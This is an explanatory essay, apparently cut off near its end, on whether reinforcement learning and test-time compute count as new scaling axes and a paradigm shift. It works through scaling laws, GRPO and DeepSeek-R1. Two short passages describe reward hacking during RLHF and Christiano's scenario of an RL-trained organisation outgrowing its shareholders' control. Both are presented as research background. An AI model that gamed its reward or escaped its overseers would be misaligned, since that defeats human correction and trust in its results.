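# Reinforcement learning and test-time compute as new scaling axes, and whether they were a paradigm shift

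## The question and the background it needs

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one in September 2024, and by 2026 the leading developers had built the same ability into their main models. Before reasoning models, developers improved language models mostly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text. Each generation used more text and more computing power than the last. With reasoning models, developers could also increase the amount of reinforcement learning and the amount of computation a model spends on a single question. Each of these may be a new scaling axis, which is a quantity that improves performance along a predictable curve as it increases over several factors of ten.

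Most of the ingredients were old, though. Reinforcement learning is decades older than the large language model, and researchers had been getting language models to write out their steps since at least 2022, so it is unclear how new the reasoning models were. The answer matters to anyone asking whether "the current paradigm" will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly whatever cognitive work people can do. If reasoning models belong to the same paradigm as their predecessors, a slowdown in pretraining is weak evidence of how far that paradigm can go, since developers found something else to scale. If they replaced it, progress required a new idea and may well require another, and nobody has a good method for predicting when new ideas arrive.

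The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which applied it to the shared achievements and standards that guide a science until a revolution replaces them. It doesn't help much here because AI writers use it loosely, sometimes for a training recipe and sometimes for a whole theory of what produces intelligence. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, uses the heading "Conventional Post-Training Paradigm" for a two-stage procedure for training a model further after pretraining. The term has a much broader meaning when someone calls the grammar-based programs of early AI research one paradigm and deep learning another. Dropping one of the two post-training stages would change the paradigm only in the narrower sense.

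### Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI

A short argument about "prosaic" AGI, published on 19 November 2016 by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), provides a more exact test. He meant an AGI which "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" and which does not "turn up any 'unknown unknowns.'" A system has to meet both conditions. The first is that building it does not give people a new understanding of intelligence. The second is that it does not expose gaps in knowledge that nobody had identified. Which of several network designs will work best is a known unknown, because researchers can write that question down in advance.

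Within those limits, Christiano expected the builders of a prosaic AGI to find out which approach works and to fill in many details of how to design and train powerful models, such as network architectures, optimization strategies and auxiliary training objectives. He thought the field could already write code that might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and a lot of tuning. A system could therefore use a dozen new training tricks and stay within the category. Much of the dispute over reasoning models is about how large a change can be and still count as a detail.

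Prosaic AGI included reinforcement learning from the start. Christiano thought that if anyone built a superhuman prosaic AGI, they would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, because other frameworks would need new ideas to exceed human performance. This worried him because reinforcement learning optimizes a concrete, easily calculated reward, and he saw no ready way to make it carry out human wishes instead. His example was an autonomous organization that maximizes its own profit and eventually outgrows its shareholders' control.

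So OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning does not by itself show that reasoning models left the prosaic category. But Christiano's 2016 argument has limits. It predates the first GPT model, and its reinforcement learners play games and run companies. It does not describe a system that first trains on a large part of the written record and then learns from reward. Christiano also did not predict that prosaic AGI would arrive. He put the chance above 10 percent, which he thought was high enough to justify working on that case.

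Later summaries have shifted the definition a little. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, an entry on an introductory site about AI risk, quotes Christiano's two tests and then restates them as the assumption that techniques already in use will produce AGI "if scaled far enough". Taken literally, this is stricter than the original, because it excludes a new technique that rests on no new idea about intelligence, which Christiano's tests would allow. It also depends on the date at which a technique must be "already in use". Large-scale pretraining on text would have failed in 2016 and passed easily in 2022. Perhaps a one-line summary should not be given so much weight, but someone who learned the term from it will be quicker to conclude that reasoning models were a paradigm shift.

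### How developers train a language model

**Pretraining.** A language model is a neural network, essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, a program feeds the network real text, finds the probability p that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty of −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this process many times. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books.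 The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow an exam question with the answer or with the next exam question.

**Supervised fine-tuning** uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining but different text. The developer collects prompts together with the responses it would like to see, and trains the model to predict those responses token by token. This takes far less compute than pretraining, because the parameters already hold most of what the model needs, and it turns a model that continues documents into one that answers prompts. But somebody has to write or select every response, and the model learns the mistakes in them. Guo and colleagues also object that, for reasoning in particular, solutions written by people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts, and that a model that imitates its examples will not surpass them.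 The second objection rests on the idea that human patterns of reasoning may limit what a model explores, which they offered as a hypothesis when they decided to skip supervised fine-tuning in one of their experiments.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a model on its own attempts, using a score for each attempt instead of a target response. The *policy* is the model itself, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability π(o | q) to each possible response o to a question q. The *reward* is a number r that measures how good a response was. The *update* is a change to the parameters that makes high-reward responses more probable, to raise the average reward over many questions.

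Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a problem, the number the DeepSeek team used, and four are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The update makes the four responses above that average more likely and the twelve below it less likely. If all sixteen had been right, or all wrong, every reward would equal the average and the reward would give the update no direction. In this simple form, the reward also applies to the whole response, so a lucky or useless step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

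Reward is a quantity in the training procedure. The word can mislead because a model that scores highly is not necessarily trying to obtain reward. Christiano agreed with this point in a discussion under his own argument.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's ratings. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) popularized supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, and "conventional paradigm" in the DeepSeek heading refers to this sequence. Reasoning models rely mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, for instance comparing a final answer with the known solution.

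**Chain of thought** is the intermediate text that a model writes between the question and the answer. To calculate 17 × 24, a model can give a number immediately, or it can write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Writing out the steps tends to work better on hard problems because the network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so more tokens mean more calculation, and each written step becomes input for the next. The text may not faithfully record what goes on inside the network. In 2022 researchers showed that a prompt alone could get a model to write these steps, using either a few worked examples or the sentence "Let's think step by step." Developers also fine-tuned models on written-out solutions. In a reasoning model, reinforcement learning shapes the chain. For their first experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues rewarded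 correct answers and a simple layout but did not constrain the reasoning itself.

These stages can come in different orders. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The finished DeepSeek-R1 alternates between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which developers already knew. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the sequence as some fine-tuning on readable examples, then reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples that include the model's own best attempts, and then reinforcement learning on tasks of all kinds.

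### The releases, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The rest of the debate follows from a claim in OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics exam for American school students rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning, and also rose with more time spent "thinking" on each question. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining, but did not say what they were. Many of the headline scores belong to the stronger o1, which reached users only in December. On the mathematics exam, o1-preview got 44.6 percent and o1 got 74.4. Human raters also compared responses to open-ended prompts from o1-preview and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language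 tasks.

OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders could see that the method worked but had to guess at many of the details.

Alibaba followed with reasoning versions of its Qwen models in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1 (it skipped "o2" to avoid a trademark conflict with the mobile carrier O2), but only safety and security researchers could apply for access. The smaller o3-mini came out on 31 January 2025 and o3 itself on 16 April, almost four months after its results were announced. Anyone who plots AI progress against time has to choose between the announcement and release dates, and over a period of a year or two that choice can visibly change the slope.

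The guessing largely ended on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek (2025) released R1 and claimed performance on par with o1. The release stood out because the company also published a technical report on the training and put out the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it. Much of what the public knows about how to make a reasoning model comes from that report.

After that, reasoning gradually stopped being a separate line of products. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let users adjust how much the model thought, and OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its last model without a chain of thought. GPT-5, released in August 2025, came with a router that sends easier requests to a faster model and harder ones to a more deliberate model. By 2026, reasoning was a standard feature of frontier models, and developers were building on it. For example, Moonshot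 AI's Kimi K2.5, released that January, can divide a task among up to 100 sub-agents. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire o3 from ChatGPT on 26 August, twenty months after first showing it.

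## What a scaling axis is

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with reinforcement learning and with thinking time. Plenty of other things raise a model's accuracy, such as cleaner data or a better learning rate, and nobody calls them scaling axes. A quantity counts as an axis here if it meets three conditions:

- *Range*: developers can raise it over several factors of ten, and performance keeps improving as they do.
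- *Predictability*: performance follows a curve that researchers can fit to smaller runs and use to forecast larger ones.
- *Independence*: the gain does not come merely from spending more on an axis already in use.

A scaling axis must keep producing gains over a wide range, because almost anything helps a little if you increase it a little. Predictability makes a company willing to pay for a training run ten times larger than any it has tried. Independence is the hardest to check, since nearly every way of improving a model uses more computation somewhere. The best test is to put the same extra computation into the old axis and see whether the model improves as much.

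### Pretraining as the reference case

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured the loss, which is the average −log p penalty on text held back from training. When nothing else is in short supply, the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

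L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent is about 0.095 for the amount of text and 0.050 for training compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11 percent. The compute trend held over eight factors of ten. The proportions of the network mattered very little by comparison: the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

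The condition that nothing else is in short supply matters. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a joint formula for parameters and text, which gives a loss of about 2.37 for a model with a billion parameters and 22 billion tokens. With the same text, the predicted loss falls to 2.12 at 10 billion parameters, 2.02 at 100 billion and 2.00 at a trillion, then barely falls further. (These larger sizes are extrapolations.) Similarly, adding text while keeping the model's size fixed lowers the loss only up to a point.

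How should a developer divide a budget between the two? Kaplan and colleagues favoured size. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and reached a different answer. Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

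where D is the number of training tokens and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite training. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller D. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

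Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to how the 2020 experiments scheduled the size of parameter updates. A training program usually shrinks these updates over the course of a run, and the final loss is lowest when the schedule matches the length of the run. The 2020 experiments used one fixed schedule for every model. Losses measured partway through such a run are higher than those from a short run with a matching schedule. In their view, this made training on less text look less effective than it is and contributed to the advice to favour model size. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller than the ones Hoffmann and colleagues used.

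As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better on a large range of tasks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later reconstructed part of the data and disputed the reported confidence intervals, so the parameters of even the best-known scaling law are contested. The 2020 curves fitted very well but were a poor guide to spending a training budget, so a straight line on a graph guarantees less than it seems to.

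Parameters and data are probably one axis. Increasing either without the other helps only over a limited range, and both draw on the same 6ND operations, so the natural horizontal axis is pretraining compute, with a rule for dividing it between them. The case for two axes is that parameters and data run out for different reasons. A company can buy more chips, but the internet contains a limited amount of text, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeating the same text may bring diminishing returns. Still, a resource that stops helping as soon as the other stops growing is hardly an independent axis. By the same standard, if reinforcement learning kept working only when the base model grew in step, it would be closer to another term in the pretraining formula.

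Chinchilla itself opened no axis. It used an existing budget better.

### Amodei's three dynamics

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Dario Amodei published in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, distinguishes three dynamics: moving along a scaling curve, shifting the curve, and shifting the paradigm. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper.

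*Moving along the curve* means spending more. In his illustration, a model that costs $1M to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10M model 40 percent and a $100M model 60 percent. If S is the spending in millions of dollars, these figures fit

score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀ S

so every factor of ten adds 20 points. The line would reach 100 percent at $10 billion and has to bend before then. Amodei himself called this kind of analysis a bit oversimplified, because models have different strengths and one curve averages over them.

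*Shifting the curve* means getting the same performance for less money, through a better network design, more efficient use of hardware, or better hardware. With a 2x compute multiplier, reaching 40 percent costs $5M instead of $10M, and reaching 60 percent costs $50M instead of $100M. A company that still spends $10M would move from 40 to about 46 percent. Amodei wrote that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of around 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x, and he guessed that together they came to about 4x a year. On his curve, that adds 12 points a year at constant spending. But somebody has to discover each multiplier, so a company can't simply decide to buy ten times as much of one.

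*Shifting the paradigm* means that the thing being scaled "changes a bit" or that "a new type of scaling is added to the training process". From 2020 to 2023, developers mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024, it became possible to scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought as well.

This is a low bar for the word "paradigm", since pretraining stays in place and the reinforcement learning starts from an ordinary pretrained model. It also separates a paradigm shift from innovation, which may surprise people. Amodei thought that DeepSeek-V3, the pretrained model, was "the real innovation" because of its engineering, and that R1, which added the new type of scaling, was much less interesting. R1 essentially replicated o1, so he was judging the second company to use the axis. In his scheme, V3's engineering shifted the old curve, and joining the new paradigm with R1 was cheap.

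### Why an unused axis pays so well

Amodei wrote that spending $1M instead of $0.1M on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains. His curve shows why something like this would be true even if there were nothing special about reinforcement learning.

On that curve, an extra $1M is worth 20 × log₁₀(101/100), or about 0.09 points, to a company that already spends $100M. Now take an axis on which spending stands at $0.1M. The same million raises it to $1.1M, which is an elevenfold increase. Amodei gave no percentages for reinforcement learning, but if the slope were also 20 points per factor of ten, the million would buy about 21 points, some 240 times as much as on the old axis. If the slope were a hundred times shallower, it would buy 0.2 points and still be the better purchase. (This assumes that gains on the two axes simply add up, which they may not.)

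This advantage disappears as spending on the new axis grows. With the steeper slope, the next million dollars buys under 6 points, and once spending on the new axis reaches $100M, another million buys 0.09 points, the same as on the old axis. Going from $0.1M to $100M takes only three tenfold increases. Amodei expected companies to make those increases quickly, on the way to spending hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He called the period a "crossover point" during which several companies could produce good reasoning models.

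So we should expect roughly this kind of rapid improvement just after an axis opens, because the curve is logarithmic and the starting point is low. This early improvement is weak evidence about how steep the curve is, and even weaker evidence about whether the method contains a deep idea.

### Three hard cases

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. One such model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has about eighteen times as many parameters as it uses for any one token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, compared a conventional model of 4.1 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model of 26.7 billion. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The conventional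 model scored 48.6 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the mixture-of-experts model scored 57.4 percent.

Mixtures of experts look like a multiplier because they give more performance for the same compute, and Amodei listed DeepSeek's work on them among its efficiency gains. But the number of experts can also be increased, and *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) counts sparsity, the fraction of the network left idle, as an axis of its own. Sparsity does fairly well on independence, since idle experts take up memory but hardly any computation. It does worse on range. An eighteenfold ratio is only a little over one factor of ten, and Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding experts helped less as models grew, though they warn that this work fixed the number of training tokens and may have understated the benefit. "Multiplier" seems the better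 label, but there would be a good case for changing it if someone found a way to keep benefiting from more experts for another two factors of ten.

**Majority voting.** A developer can ask a base model the same question any number of times and take the most common answer, without further training. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40 percent. A vote over 11 samples is right about 75 percent of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 98 percent. If the percentages are reversed, a vote over 101 samples is right about 2 percent of the time. Over a whole exam, accuracy therefore levels off near the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely answer, even if the developer increases spending on samples by many factors of ten.

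An automatic checker that picks the best attempt removes this ceiling, but returns still diminish. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 independent copies of an AI agent on each of 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and formalizing a mathematical proof. Fifty copies achieved 81 to 100 percent of the improvement that 100 achieved. They explain that if scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is about μ + σ√(2 ln N). By this approximation, doubling the improvement from ten attempts would take ten thousand attempts. Repeated sampling was already a way to use test-time compute well before o1.

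**Longer context.** The context is the text a model can take into account at once. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens and found that predictions improve with the amount of preceding text, again following a power law. Cheng and colleagues extended their contexts to 32,768 tokens. So context has some range and a curve, at least for predicting the next token. Whether a longer context helps with a task depends on whether the additional text contains anything useful for it.

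Context length also does poorly on independence. Cheng and colleagues took one model at three points in its pretraining and gave each version the same extra training on long texts. On a test of tracking variables through a long document, the versions scored 83.2, 87.2 and 89.0 percent, from least to most pretraining, so skill with long contexts depended partly on pretraining. Context length is perhaps better regarded as a limit that developers have to raise so that other things can grow, including the chain of thought, which has to fit inside it.

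### The axes announced in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed several more axes since the reasoning models appeared. Looped computation, memory tables and parallel agents are three of the better-documented ones.

**Looped computation.** A looped model passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) calls looping an "orthogonal scaling axis". In its experiments on models of 140 and 370 million parameters, the best number of loops for a fixed parameter count grew as compute to the power 0.40. A formula fitted to these runs predicted the loss of models not used in the fit to within 1.3 percent. This is good evidence that looping scales predictably, but the models averaged only 2 to 12 loops in training, and running a finished model for more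 loops than its training average brought almost no improvement.

In a more damaging paper from the same month, *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) tested whether running a block r times is as good as having r different blocks. They fitted the Hoffmann formula to 116 training runs, counting the looped parameters r^φ times. A φ of 1 would mean that a repeat is as good as a new block, and a φ of 0 that it adds nothing. They measured 0.46. A model of 410 million parameters with four loops performed about as well as an ordinary model of 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model of a billion, which would have performed better.

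The two results are compatible, because Prairie and colleagues fixed the number of parameters and Schwethelm and colleagues fixed the computation. Looping is useful when memory is limited, but it is a less effective way to spend pretraining compute than the existing one, so in its basic form it does not meet the independence criterion. A different design could change that verdict. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ to 0.65 by improving how information passes between loops, and Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, found that looped mixtures of experts scale better than standard models, although conventional looped models do not. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that models that reuse parameters do slightly better for their size but need more computation.

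**Memory.** Cheng and colleagues built Engram, a very large table in which the model looks up the last two or three tokens. The lookup is meant to replace the several layers of computation a network would otherwise use to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. They call the table a "new axis of sparsity". Each token needs only a fixed number of lookups, so the table can grow without extra computation per token. When they enlarged it from about 260,000 entries to 10 million, the loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales.

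Of the three proposals, this one comes nearest to meeting the conditions. It has a curve, and it uses memory, whereas the older axis uses computation. Its range is a factor of 39, which is promising but short of several factors of ten. The effects at larger scale are modest so far. Moving part of a 26.7-billion-parameter model's capacity from experts to the table raised its MMLU score from 57.4 to 60.4 percent. Then more than tripling the table's size raised the score only to 60.6 percent and slightly lowered scores on two of the coding tests. Cheng and colleagues suspect they did not train the larger version for long enough.

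**Parallel agents.** *WideSeek-R1* (2026) proposes "width scaling", in which a lead agent divides a search task among subagents that work in parallel. In experiments with up to ten subagents, the untrained model got worse at ten, while a version trained by reinforcement learning to coordinate was still improving. Wang and colleagues tested up to 100 agents and compared three ways to organize them. Ten separate teams of ten, with the best team's result kept, beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested one that large. On all four, the single team did worse with 100 members than with 64.

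Neither paper shows the range expected of a scaling axis, and parallel agents are probably not independent of the test-time axis, since running more agents spends more computation on a question. Wang and colleagues present their method as a better way to scale test-time compute. That seems right, because it increases the gains from an axis that developers already had. The method also depends on a reliable checker. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on general tasks and found that parallel attempts were of limited use because of a "verification gap", meaning that a model may produce a good answer among several but fail to choose it.

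Papers don't even number these proposed axes consistently. *Loop-μP* (2026) describes the number of loops as a third axis, after network width and depth. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe the same technique as a "third pathway" after more data and chain of thought, and acknowledge that its value at the frontier is unproven. In much of this literature, "axis" means a quantity for which researchers have fitted a trend over whatever range they could afford to test, often on models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

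New scaling axes are rare under the stricter conditions, so if reinforcement learning and test-time compute meet them, that sets the two apart from nearly everything else announced in these two years. But meeting the conditions wouldn't be enough to make them a paradigm shift. If someone enlarged the Engram table by another factor of a thousand and the loss stayed on its trend line, the table's size would be a scaling axis by any reasonable definition. The result would still be a language model with a very good table of stored phrases, and nobody would have learned anything fundamental about intelligence from building it.

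## Reinforcement learning as a scaling axis

A developer can scale up reinforcement learning by training for more steps, using more problems in each step, or having the model attempt each problem more times. All three repeat the same short procedure, and some of the limits on scaling follow from the arithmetic of a single step.

### One training step

In each step of RLVR, the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the answers differ. A program scores each answer 1 or 0, and the training software turns these rewards into *advantages*, which measure how each answer did compared with the others. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely, and the updated model attempts the next batch.

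For R1, DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the advantage of answer i is

a_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, and if seven were correct, each would get only +0.38. The update therefore pushes hardest on a rare success at a hard problem or a rare failure at an easy one.

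GRPO also limits how far the model can move at once. It multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Once this ratio passes 1 + ε, making a good answer more probable brings no further benefit. The *DeepSeek-R1* report gives ε = 10 for the finished model's first stage of reinforcement learning, a loose limit that allows an elevenfold increase. GRPO also adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which the DeepSeek team replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

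Every advantage is zero when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, so the base model must already succeed sometimes. At a success rate of 1 in 10, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer about 81 percent of the time. At 1 in 1,000, the figure is 1.6 percent, so the developer must generate about sixty groups to get one that helps. A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct solution, so it could not start learning this way.

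The same waste returns as the model improves and starts to get everything right. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that dropping the all-right and all-wrong groups from the calculation improved the final model. Permanently removing problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time also helped.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

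DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment skipped supervised fine-tuning, which makes it a fairly pure test of this procedure. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A program judged accuracy by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by compiling the model's code and running it on test cases. The rewards for accuracy and layout had equal weight.

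Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics exam that OpenAI also used to test o1, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to 23. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent.

The answers also got steadily longer, although nobody rewarded length. The DeepSeek team took this as a sign that the model had learned on its own that more thinking helps. That is probably part of the explanation, but Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-Zero* that methods like GRPO can have a built-in bias towards length. In one of their comparisons, a model allowed 32,000 tokens wrote much longer answers than one allowed 16,000, but earned only slightly more reward.

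R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Some of the accuracy gain that seems to come from reinforcement learning therefore comes from letting the model write more, and a chart of accuracy against training steps can't show how much each contributed.

Two estimates put the compute for this reinforcement learning well below that for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75 percent of pretraining compute. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated about 20 percent for R1 in its 2025 analysis *How far can reasoning models scale?* The two models were trained differently, and Epoch's figure is an outside estimate based on a guess of 2 trillion generated tokens. Even for the best-documented reasoning model, then,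 the estimates differ by about a factor of five.

### Why RLHF stayed short

Developers have used RLHF since 2022, but it remained a brief stage near the end of training because the reward model learns from a limited set of human ratings and makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of any answer that scores well, including answers that score well only because of a mistake. As training continues, the model produces more of these answers, and its score keeps rising after its answers have stopped getting better. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

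DeepSeek ran into this problem with the finished R1, which needed a learned reward for general requests that have no checkable answer. The team trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using DeepSeek-V3 in place of human raters. V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the team discarded pairs that were too close and balanced the lengths of good and bad responses. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that more could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero, by comparison, trained against automatic checks for 10,400 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* adds that learned rewards were feasible that late in R1's training only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

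An automatic check is harder to exploit because it compares the answer with a fact. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 in a bizarre way and gets 408 still has the right answer. But a program can pass every test supplied and fail on other inputs, and faulty reasoning can produce the right number. Checks also become less reliable on harder problems, where a correct answer may take many forms. For these problems, Tang and colleagues replaced their matching rules with a language model. This judge was itself a learned model, but it only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference, which is a much narrower task than deciding which of two essays people would prefer.

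So RLVR can run for a long time, but only on tasks where somebody can supply answers or tests. Pretraining doesn't have this restriction, because it can use any text.

### The fitted curves

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether RLVR follows a predictable curve. Most of their runs trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and they measured its pass rate, the average share of its answers that were correct, on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. For a fixed model and fixed training data, they fitted

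R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the run has achieved half of its total gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had an asymptote of 0.61, and one of their fits gave it an exponent of about 2. To illustrate the curve with invented values, if R₀ is 0.21 and C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.41 at 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 at 8,000, 0.59 at 16,000 and 0.606 at 40,000. Another tenfold increase, to 400,000, adds less than half a percentage point. Nearly all the gain comes between one-tenth of the midpoint and ten times it.

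Under a power law, by contrast, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same proportion, about 11 percent with the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for pretraining. Some of this difference comes from the choice of measure, since a pass rate cannot exceed 1 and has to level off. Pretraining loss also has a floor, the term E in the Hoffmann formula, but E depends on how unpredictable text is, and 0.61 is well short of a perfect score.

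The asymptote, A, also depends on details that have little to do with reinforcement learning itself. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher asymptote and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the compute. Most other choices, including the order of the problems and how the software averages over answers, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its limit. It seems best to regard A as the limit of one setup, which a developer can raise by changing the setup.

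Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly forecast the pass rate up to 100,000. Nobody outside the leading companies could have shown this in 2024, but the forecast covers only a doubling of compute. Their fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so the largest run tests the curve over a little less than two orders of magnitude, whereas the pretraining curve held over eight. OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3 covers about four, but OpenAI did not say exactly what it was measuring, and Epoch AI had to infer that the horizontal axis showed compute for reinforcement learning.

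Later work supports the regularity of the scaling more than its exact shape. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Both fitted with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), and both extrapolated well to twice the compute in mathematics, though less well in coding and planning. Only the sigmoid has a ceiling, so if both fit almost perfectly, the data don't determine where that ceiling is.

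Predictability may also depend on the task. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on two video games. The agents' average scores did not extrapolate well, but their Elo ratings, which rank agents by how often one beats another, extrapolated well over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. Each tenfold increase added 224 to 241 Elo points, enough to beat an agent trained with a tenth of the compute about four times in five. But in one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with the compute budget, and Zheng and colleagues argue from this that some environments will have no scaling law.

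### Dividing the compute

Pretraining has a rule for splitting a budget between parameters and text. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, looked for a similar rule within reinforcement learning. They measured the budget by the number of answers the model generates:

answers = problems per step × attempts per problem × steps

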